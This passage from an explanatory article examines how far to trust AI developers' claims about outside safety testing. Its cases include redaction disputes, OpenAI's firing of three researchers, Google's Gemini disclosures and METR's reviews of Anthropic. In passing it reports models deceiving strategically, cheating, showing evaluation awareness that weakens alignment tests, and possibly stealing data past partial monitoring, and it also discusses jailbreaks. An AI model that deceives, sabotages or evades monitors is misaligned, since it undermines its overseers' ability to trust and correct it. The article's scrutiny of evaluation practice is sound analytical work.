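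The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in raised similar concerns. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two organisations said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but a change of emphasis can matter a great deal to someone who reads only the summary. They also admitted that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction.

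A reader commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That became less true in September 2026, when several developers publicly promised outside scrutiny and only a few organisations could provide it.

### The disputes of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that, in private, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

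The companies reasonably fear losing trade secrets, but the information they want to protect can also be evidence of risk. For example, details of a training method might help a competitor and also explain why a model had learned to cheat. If the developer has the final say on what counts as a secret, an evaluator may have to publish its conclusion without the best evidence for it.

Both companies disputed Reuters' account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major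 redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that new evaluators need its approval for their reports. SecureBio also needs approval in the first of its three tiers.

On 14 October METR published its own proposal. NDTV reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR, with no Anthropic veto over METR's findings. OpenAI's November agreements met only part of the proposal.

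| METR's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only, unless Apollo involves OpenAI first | Approved researchers only |
| Openness about limits on access | METR will describe them | Apollo can explain them | Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined |
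| Openness about redactions | METR can dispute them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI is closest to METR's proposal on transparency and furthest from it on interviews. Apollo's terms also forbid OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The principles OpenAI published in September would give developers a chance to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. A delay makes sense for a working attack on a safeguard, which criminals could copy, but without a deadline a company could hold back a finding until the model was out of date.

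### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

During these negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

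Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that they feared the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

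In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

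The two accounts are partly compatible. If an employee gave METR information that OpenAI had not cleared for release, OpenAI could call this a breach of policy and the employee could call it doing his job. Neither side has published what the three shared or what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and both would be needed to decide between the accounts.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell evaluators less, and they often know about problems that aren't written down. According to CNBC, Balesni said some former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Clear written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and the employees.

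Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All three former employees still criticised the terms. By Mowshowitz's summary, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but no one outside OpenAI and its foundation has a role in that process.

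## How much a claim without published methods or findings should persuade

Most readers of a developer's claim about outside testing will never see the contract, the transcripts or the evaluator's draft. They must decide how much to believe based on a sentence or two in a model report. Google's December 2023 statement about outside tests of its first Gemini models is a good example.

The current edition of *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its Gemini models, calls the testers "independent external groups who are domain experts", while the first edition called them only partners.

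### Six claims in one statement

In this statement, Google asserted only that outsiders designed and ran tests on certain risks. Because the stated aim was to find blind spots, a reader may also infer that the testers found something, that Google acted on it, and that the model is safer as a result.

If each of the six claims in a chain like this is, say, 80% likely given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. It is therefore better to judge the claims one at a time, and outsiders can check some of them without details of the tests.

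| Claim | What Google published about Gemini 1.0 | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests took place | Testers had a December 2023 version for several weeks | A named evaluator confirms it and gives dates | The evaluator denies it, or the dates don't fit |
| Outsiders designed them | Testers chose their methods and prompts and wrote their own reports | The evaluator outlines its methods | The developer supplied the prompts or the scoring |
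| They covered certain risks | A list of subjects | The evaluator works in that field and says how many tasks it ran | Only a handful of questions on the subject |
| They found something | Nothing | A dated finding, even with the details removed | The evaluator says it found nothing new |
| The developer acted | Nothing about the outside findings | A dated change that matches the finding | The same failure in a later version |
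| The model is safer | Nothing that isolates the effect of the tests | The same test before and after the change | A repeat test with the same or a worse result |

The claim that tests took place is the most credible. Inventing them would be risky for a large company, because the supposed testers and many of its own staff would know. But the tests can't have been finished when Google first published the statement, and may not have begun. Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, and the testers had several weeks with a version of Gemini Ultra from that month. Google may have been relying on earlier tests that it has never described, or just describing its usual practice. The work could still have been useful, since Google did not release Ultra until February 2024.

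Google says it gave each group guidance on the scope of its tests and made its own experts available for input. Only the testers could say how much they relied on this help. The groups could turn off some safety filters, but Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, to reflect what an ordinary user would see. That limited what the testers could learn about the model without them, however freely they wrote their prompts.

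Google listed the subjects outsiders tested, from weapons risks to autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help, but not how thoroughly they tested each one. Biology would count as covered whether a virologist attacked the model for a week or an amateur typed ten questions into a chat window. For its internal tests, Google reported that experts judged the model's answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of three fields, and that it had used more than 360 questions on chemical hazards. It gave no such numbers for the outside tests.

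Google came closest to reporting an outside finding in its account of red teaming, where its staff worked with outside experts. Simple jailbreaks worked on early versions of the model, which answered requests that promoted violence or self-harm, and Google says it mitigated this in later models. But Google doesn't say whether its staff or the outside experts found the problem, so this is not evidence of a blind spot.

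### What Google disclosed about later models

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google disclosed that outside testers had the model for several weeks and could turn off its safety filters. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) added that Google had paid the groups, which included companies and civil society organisations, and that they had given it their prompts and the model's responses along with their conclusions. An auditor could therefore still check the findings if Google has kept the files and allows access. Google also acknowledged that the outsiders had not tested any of its Flash models or the final version of 2.5 Pro.

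Details like these let readers check one statement against another. According to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google published a model card for 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025 without mentioning outside tests, then added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April. But Google says it focused the outside testing on a version labelled "Preview 05-06", which suggests 6 May, so the April card must refer to something earlier. The two statements are compatible, because Google also says that outsiders tested early versions of the model. However, the only outside testing it has described in any detail seems to have started after the public had a version of 2.5 Pro.

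Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google also did not respond that April when asked the simpler question of whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators. Google had signed a pledge to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. Its silence does not prove that the evaluators had no access, but if they did, Google could easily have said so.

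Google was much more open about results in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It summarised what outsiders had found in six areas:

- **Chemical and biological risks:** the model could save time for trained users but gave little help to others, and sometimes made them do worse.
- **Radiological and nuclear risks:** "moderate" potential for misuse, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic.
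- **Cyber-security:** faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but weaker on hard ones.
- **Extremism and harm to democracy:** few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts.
- **Sabotage of AI research:** more able than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable on complex tasks.
- **Deception:** a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances.

Google says four of these results agreed with its internal tests: those on chemical and biological risks, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber-security, and sabotage. This agreement is useful confirmation, but it means the outsiders exposed no blind spot in those areas. The deception finding is more persuasive evidence that the testers were free to report bad news, because Google had little to gain from publishing it. Google argued that the behaviour was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model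 lacked stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues later disputed the premise of this argument when they reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google credits each of these results to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell who the testers were or how many took part. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that known testers could have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. Google did name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial with several models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it has no general rule against naming outsiders.

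The complaint seems fair, because Google disclosed less about who tested Gemini 3 Pro than about what they found, although testers' names are usually far less sensitive than their findings. Names also let readers look for conflicts of interest. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists US CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's AI red team, with the subjects each one tested. It gives the longest period of access as two to three weeks and records that at least one evaluator had a helpful-only or base model. Readers who know that Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI can give its findings less weight than those of the two government bodies, but they can't make that adjustment for Gemini 3 Pro's testers.

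Google is not the only developer that withholds its testers' names. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said it preferred not to disclose them, while OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among those it had worked with.

A report's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent outside tests on weapons risks, cyber-security and manipulation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's 217 pages but complained that he often found scores he had no way to interpret.

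### A sentence that would have appeared anyway

Readers also need to ask what the developer would have published if the tests had gone badly. A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose 20% of new models have a serious problem. Outside testers detect a real problem 70% of the time, and when there is none they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have a problem, and the testers miss it in 60 of them. They correctly clear 720 of the other 800, so 780 models get a clean report and 60 of those have a problem. If the developers publish every report, a reader who sees a clean one can lower their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 60/780, or about 8%.

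Now suppose that the developers replace 80% of the adverse reports with a reassuring sentence, such as "independent experts tested the model before release", and publish the same sentence whenever a report is clean. The testers produce 220 adverse reports, of which 140 are correct and 80 are false alarms. The developers replace 112 of the correct ones and 64 of the false alarms. The sentence now appears for 956 models, and 172 of those have a problem, so a reader who sees it should put the chance of a problem at 172/956, or about 18%. The tests are as good as before, but a reader learns very little from the sentence, because 20% of all the models have a problem.

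Let *s* be the chance that testers detect a real problem, *f* the chance of a false alarm, and *h* the share of adverse reports that the developer replaces. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds of a problem after reading the sentence = odds before × (1 − *s* + *hs*) / (1 − *f* + *hf*)

When *h* is 1, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The table shows the results for the testers above and for much better testers, who detect 95% of real problems.

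| Share of adverse reports replaced | Chance of a problem, testers who detect 70% | Chance of a problem, testers who detect 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 15% | 12% |
| 80% | 18% | 17% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Testers' skill matters a lot when the developer publishes everything, but hardly at all when it replaces most of the bad results. So if a developer promotes its evaluators' skill but can veto what they publish, the veto matters more than the skill.

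A published adverse report keeps its full weight as evidence. In this example, it raises the chance of a problem to 140/220, or 64%, whatever the value of *h*. That is one reason to take the deception finding about Gemini 3 Pro seriously.

The example leaves out repairs. A developer might reasonably publish the reassuring sentence after fixing a problem. If the developers had fixed half of the 112 real problems behind their replaced reports, the figure would fall from 18% to about 12%. But a reader can count only the repairs that some evidence supports. The example also assumes that a developer is equally likely to replace a mild report and an alarming one. If it is more likely to replace the alarming ones, the sentence is even less reassuring about the worst dangers.

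Nobody outside a company knows its value of *h*, but they can roughly estimate it from the company's record. Google has published at least one unflattering outside result, so its *h* was below 100% in 2025. The value is probably higher for a company that has described years of outside testing without reporting an unfavourable finding. When a company writes a statement before the results are in, *h* is effectively 100%, because the company would have published the statement whatever the testers found. The original Gemini statement appears to have been written this way, at least for the tests of the December version. It was reasonable evidence that Google had a testing programme, but almost no evidence about the model's safety.

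### Three numbers that give no secrets away

A developer that can't publish its findings could still publish how many problems its own staff found, how many the outside evaluators found, and how many both found. Suppose these numbers are 20, 15 and 10. Then the two teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, and the developer's staff missed at least the five that only the outsiders found.

The overlap also allows an estimate of how many problems neither team found. The outsiders rediscovered 10 of the insiders' 20 problems, which suggests that they find about half of whatever is there. If their 15 problems are half of the total, the total is 30. In general, where *A* and *B* are the numbers each team found and *C* is the number both found:

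estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

This is the Lincoln index, which biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a later catch. Here it gives an estimate of about five undiscovered problems. With counts this small, the estimate could easily be off by several even if its assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the outsiders are as likely to find a problem the insiders found as one they missed. This fails when the teams share blind spots. Suppose that the model has 50 problems, 20 of them too well hidden for either team to find. The teams could still report 20, 15 and 10, because those numbers come from the 30 easier problems. The index would again give 30 and miss all 20 hidden ones. Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, so it is sensible to treat it as closer to a minimum.

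The error can also go the other way. If the developer gives the outsiders its list of known problems and they avoid repeating that work, the overlap shrinks for reasons unrelated to the model. With an overlap of one, the same formula gives 300. The index makes sense only if the two teams search separately, for example with the developer's list sealed until the outsiders finish.

A count also doesn't show how severe the problems are. Five undiscovered problems might be five awkward refusals, or one of them might be a working route to a biological weapon. Separate counts for each level of severity would help, if someone defined the levels before the search began. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one problem. Ten phrasings of the same jailbreak could count as one finding or ten, and a developer that wanted a low total could merge them.

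Even so, three numbers are far more informative than a sentence about blind spots, and they would be hard for criminals or competitors to exploit. The evaluator could confirm them publicly without describing any findings.

### What anyone can test on the released model

According to AISI, government evaluators agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. Once a model is public, other people can repeat part of an evaluation by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests, trying known jailbreaks, running public benchmarks, and testing its performance with their own harness.

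For some models, a member of the public can come close to repeating what the official testers did. Google's outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro through AI Studio, its public platform for programmers, with the same control over the safety filters as other users. Someone with an account, the right expertise and a few weeks could have done similar work on that version. But they could not have repeated the tests of GPT-5 that used a helpful-only version.

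Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards, and that most report only one set. In a case study, they found that GPT-4o had both strong dangerous capabilities and a high rate of compliance with harmful requests, which is more worrying than either result alone. A member of the public testing a closed model mostly sees how it behaves with its safeguards on, and can only guess how it would behave without them from whatever gets past them.

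Outsiders also can't repeat tests on versions the developer has withdrawn or never released. The final Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from the preview the testers had. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google says outsiders tested "a similar earlier version" and that its own tests showed no material change in capability afterwards. Readers have to trust that the versions were similar, although a large gap between the published findings and the public model's behaviour would be a reason to doubt it.

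A successful replication is stronger evidence than a failed one. If an outsider gets the released model to produce something that the developer said it had blocked, the developer's claim is false, at least for that version and that method. If the outsider fails, the developer may have fixed the problem, but it is also possible that a filter is hiding it, the original finding was wrong, or the outsider was less skilled than the original testers.

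A small difference between two scores is weak evidence for or against a claim. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so someone who repeats the test with similar questions and gets 87% has not contradicted the original score. When a developer publishes a score without an interval, it is harder for others to tell whether a different result is a real discrepancy.

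### When secrecy is reasonable

The Canadian institute argues for openness by default, but it accepts that evaluators should withhold some things. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may need detailed questions and correct answers that would also help someone build one. A full account of a successful jailbreak is dangerous for the same reason. Test questions can also lose their value once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The institute thinks evaluators need to hold back a large proportion of a test set to reduce that risk substantially.

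UK AISI, which belongs to an international network of government evaluators, also supports limiting some disclosure, so these reasons are not merely company excuses. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) proposes "selective disclosure", in which different audiences get different amounts of detail. The developer may need everything, governments and other trusted bodies may receive sensitive material under controls, and the public gets enough to interpret the results. A competent body may therefore have seen a great deal even when the public sees nothing.

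Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The pledge Google signed lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", although they are supposed to share it with their home governments. Mowshowitz found that Google kept its account of Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards vague for this reason. Some vagueness is justified, because an exact description of a filter can help both competitors and attackers.

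But the reasons for secrecy apply mostly to methods and content. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they made and validated it, and perhaps provide invented examples. Publishing the testers' names, the dates, the model version and the number of findings is rarely dangerous. Still, naming a small laboratory that holds details of unpatched jailbreaks could make it a target for hackers, and revealing that a nuclear specialist spent three months on one model might hint at what that person found. In such cases, the developer could say that it is withholding the name for security reasons and let a government evaluator confirm that the tester exists.

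Readers can roughly check whether a company needs to keep a detail secret by looking at what other companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each company included some useful details that the other two left out. If a competitor has published the same kind of detail without apparent harm, a company needs a better reason to withhold it than a general appeal to safety.

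A good reason for secrecy makes a developer's silence less suspicious, but it doesn't make the sentence the developer did publish any more informative. A reader who fully accepts Google's reasons for withholding its testers' findings still doesn't know what the testers found. In the example with 1,000 models, a reader would still be left at 18% if the developers had replaced those reports to keep weapons information from criminals.

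### Questions to ask about a claim

The questions below run roughly from the easiest to answer to the hardest.

1. Is the developer describing an aim, a general practice, or a result for this particular model?
2. Who did the tests, and have they confirmed it themselves?
3. When did they do them, and on which version? Was it the version that the public received?
4. How long did they have, and could they turn off the safeguards?
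5. Who chose the subjects and wrote the tests?
6. What did the testers find, and is any of it unflattering to the developer?
7. Had the developer's own staff already found it?
8. What did the developer change, and did anyone repeat the test afterwards?
9. Would the developer have published the same words if the results had been bad?

The right answer is "cannot be determined" when the published evidence would look the same whether the claim was true or false. A company that publishes no findings may have received excellent reports or terrible ones, so "probably not" would be as much a guess as "probably". "The evidence is weak" applies when there is some evidence, as there is for Gemini 3 Pro. Google did not name the testers, which makes their results less convincing, but it would have been less likely to publish the result about deception if nobody had found any deception.

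Failing to answer one question doesn't always prevent a reader from answering the others. A reader who can't find out who the testers were may still have good reason to think they existed. But a reader who can't tell whether the testers found anything also can't tell whether the developer had missed it or fixed it, so questions 7 and 8 get the same answer as question 6.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a claim of this kind in April 2026. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company says it gives third-party evaluators an early version of the model. They test several subjects, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and probe the boundary between the requests that the model answers and those it refuses. The tests probably took place, and xAI is open about the version being an early one. It doesn't name the evaluators in that passage or say how long they had. It does report that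 Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack, but that result comes from xAI's own set of questions. Whether the outsiders found anything that xAI had missed cannot be determined from its account of their work.

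## Reading a redacted report

Readers learn far more from an evaluator's own report than from a developer's short description of outside testing, but the developer often has the right to remove what it considers secret before the report is published. A redaction statement is the evaluator's note on whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR has published several about its work on Anthropic. In one case Anthropic removed nothing, and in another it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

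### How a redaction statement works

The evaluator sees the full evidence and writes a report. The developer marks the passages it wants removed, and the evaluator publishes the rest along with the statement.

Suppose an evaluator writes that a company monitors only 40% of its AI agents' sessions, so an agent could probably steal data unnoticed. The company removes the percentage because it might help an attacker. Readers now see the conclusion without the reason for it, and may think the evaluator was guessing. If the evaluator says that the company removed a figure the conclusion depended on, readers know there was a reason, though they can't judge how good it was.

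Suppose the company removes only the name of its monitoring software, and the evaluator states that no conclusion depended on it. The published evidence should then be enough to support the conclusions, so any gap a reader finds in the argument is probably a real weakness.

The exact wording of a statement about redactions matters. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR stated that it had described all the important redactions in the text. Under the second wording, there could be any number of important redactions, so readers have to look for the descriptions.

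A redaction statement covers only what happened between the evaluator's draft and the public version. Readers still have to trust that the developer supplied accurate and complete evidence, and that the evaluator interpreted it well and has a sensible idea of what is important. After reviewing Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR said it had to assume good faith for many of the company's answers. It did not think its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

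Evidence can also be missing from a public report without any redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a non-public document in which Anthropic set out some of the evidence for its February risk report. The document included an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. A reader looking for blacked-out passages in the public report would not have known this document existed.

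Access to unpublished material can also reveal ordinary mistakes. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey in the February report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample, in which a single answer can matter more. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

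### Three METR reports on Anthropic

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions and help cause a catastrophe. In this case the redactions were to Anthropic's report, and METR could read the redacted text. According to the full review (METR, 2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version, shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and answered more than two dozen questions.

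METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment tests. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed more. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Any reader can weigh that evidence without seeing the five passages.

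METR published reviews of two versions of the report, the one it received on 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. It recommends the review of the earlier version. An appendix lists the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see how Anthropic's revisions affected METR's opinion. If METR had reviewed only the final version, readers would not have learned from its review about any problem that Anthropic had already fixed.

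The second report appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes, which the reviewers describe as wording changes, clarifications and an improvement in methodology.

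Readers can therefore assume that Anthropic did not cut anything from this review. But Anthropic had a veto, so readers can't assume it would have let METR publish a harsher review. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. A report may have no redactions simply because the evaluator saw little confidential information.

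The third report, on AI research and development at Anthropic, appeared on 5 November and had the opposite problem. METR had seen a great deal, and said that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

| | Sabotage report, March | Misalignment section, October | AI research and development, November |
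|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to questions | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic removed | Five passages from its own report | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main thing readers lack | The five passages | Evidence beyond the risk report, which METR did not see either | Much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions |

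Readers learn more about Anthropic from the November report than from the October one, even though much more of the November report's evidence is missing. Before November, they had Anthropic's own estimates of its acceleration, but none from an outsider who had seen the internal data.

### What METR saw in autumn 2026

METR's staff worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. METR worries that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous new capabilities could appear suddenly.

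METR's small team took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, and used the free tokens that Anthropic supplied mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR received, so Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary. METR had test scores for unreleased models and figures on the computing power used in training. It could also see how efficiently Anthropic had used that power over time, how many staff Anthropic employed, and how much of its progress the company attributed to particular people. Other records covered AI use inside the company, including spending on AI agents and the amount of code staff had produced. Anthropic also shared its own analyses and a forecast for a future model.

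Even this access had limits. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, but excluded some particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. These gaps are harder to assess than the redactions, because METR could not say whether seeing the material would have changed its conclusions.

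METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up research. The researchers could probably explain data that outsiders would have misread, but if they had misunderstood something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

### The estimate that progress has doubled

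METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's index combining results from many tests, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This implies that the company made about two years of progress in one.

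The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the statistical uncertainty in one method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also draws on other evidence, some of which readers can't see.

The result also depends on whose models METR counts. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Another possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals.

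Unreleased models matter to the estimate because a single jump can look like faster progress. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 the next. It may have risen by 9.5 points in each half of that year, or by 5 points in each half, as before, with a single jump of 9 points in the middle. In the second case, progress has already returned to its old pace. Only models from after the jump can show which explanation is right.

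Mowshowitz applies this point to the real data, arguing that the public models alone could suggest that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the internal models included three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Outsiders therefore can't check the data points that best distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

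Anthropic could make these results easier to check without revealing how it built the models. If it releases the models, it could say which public name corresponds to each of METR's model numbers, and anyone could then compare the models' scores with METR's account. This would otherwise be difficult because METR's names for the models differ from the ones Anthropic uses internally.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, where models may improve faster than they do in ordinary work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If an index rose by 10 points a year in a slow period but would normally have risen by 13, then a later rise of 19 points a year is 1.9 times the slow rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one.

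METR also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, in a text translated into German on uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and further automation of research could add to the acceleration. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

In the same text, METR says it would normally find a large acceleration surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and AI progress depends on more computing power. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in the acceleration after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained. Their initial doubts make the conclusion somewhat more credible, but it could still be wrong if the people who supplied and explained the data shared a mistaken interpretation.

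### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration. Its guess is about 80%, which it considers very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

A reader can use the 80% figure to estimate roughly how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI's help. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds 0.72, and other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would therefore be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. This assumes the effects add together, which may not be true if AI makes other improvements more effective.

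The published evidence for the 80% is largely interviews and surveys. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon become more important. The surveys include the Slack polls that METR gave very little weight. The 12-fold gain staff reported in those polls was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

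METR was much more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as an explanation. In its full analysis, METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms, according to a METR post that ETV Bharat reproduced. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could share, so readers know that METR is confident about compute but can't check the calculation.

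### Which conclusions a reader can check

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't judge its strength for themselves.

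The main conclusions differ in how much a reader can check from public evidence.

| Conclusion | Can a reader check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made about two years of progress in one | The arithmetic, yes | It follows from the estimate of 1.9 |
| Test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Partly | Anyone can test released models, but not unreleased ones |
| Progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled | Partly | The index supports it, but METR also relied on redacted evidence |
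| AI caused most of the acceleration | Mostly on trust | METR summarises interviews and surveys, but the 80% is its own guess |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | On trust | The figures are internal to Anthropic |
| Nothing is clearly about to slow progress | On trust | Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

METR is confident about training compute but not about bottlenecks, and readers can't check either conclusion. The one about bottlenecks deserves more caution because METR's view of them kept changing during the study. Readers therefore have the least evidence about whether progress will accelerate further, which is probably the most important question for safety.

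METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it all together. According to Infobae, METR says the public must trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers have to trust that judgement as well as METR's honesty, because another honest team could have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion.

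### What Anthropic left out of its public August report

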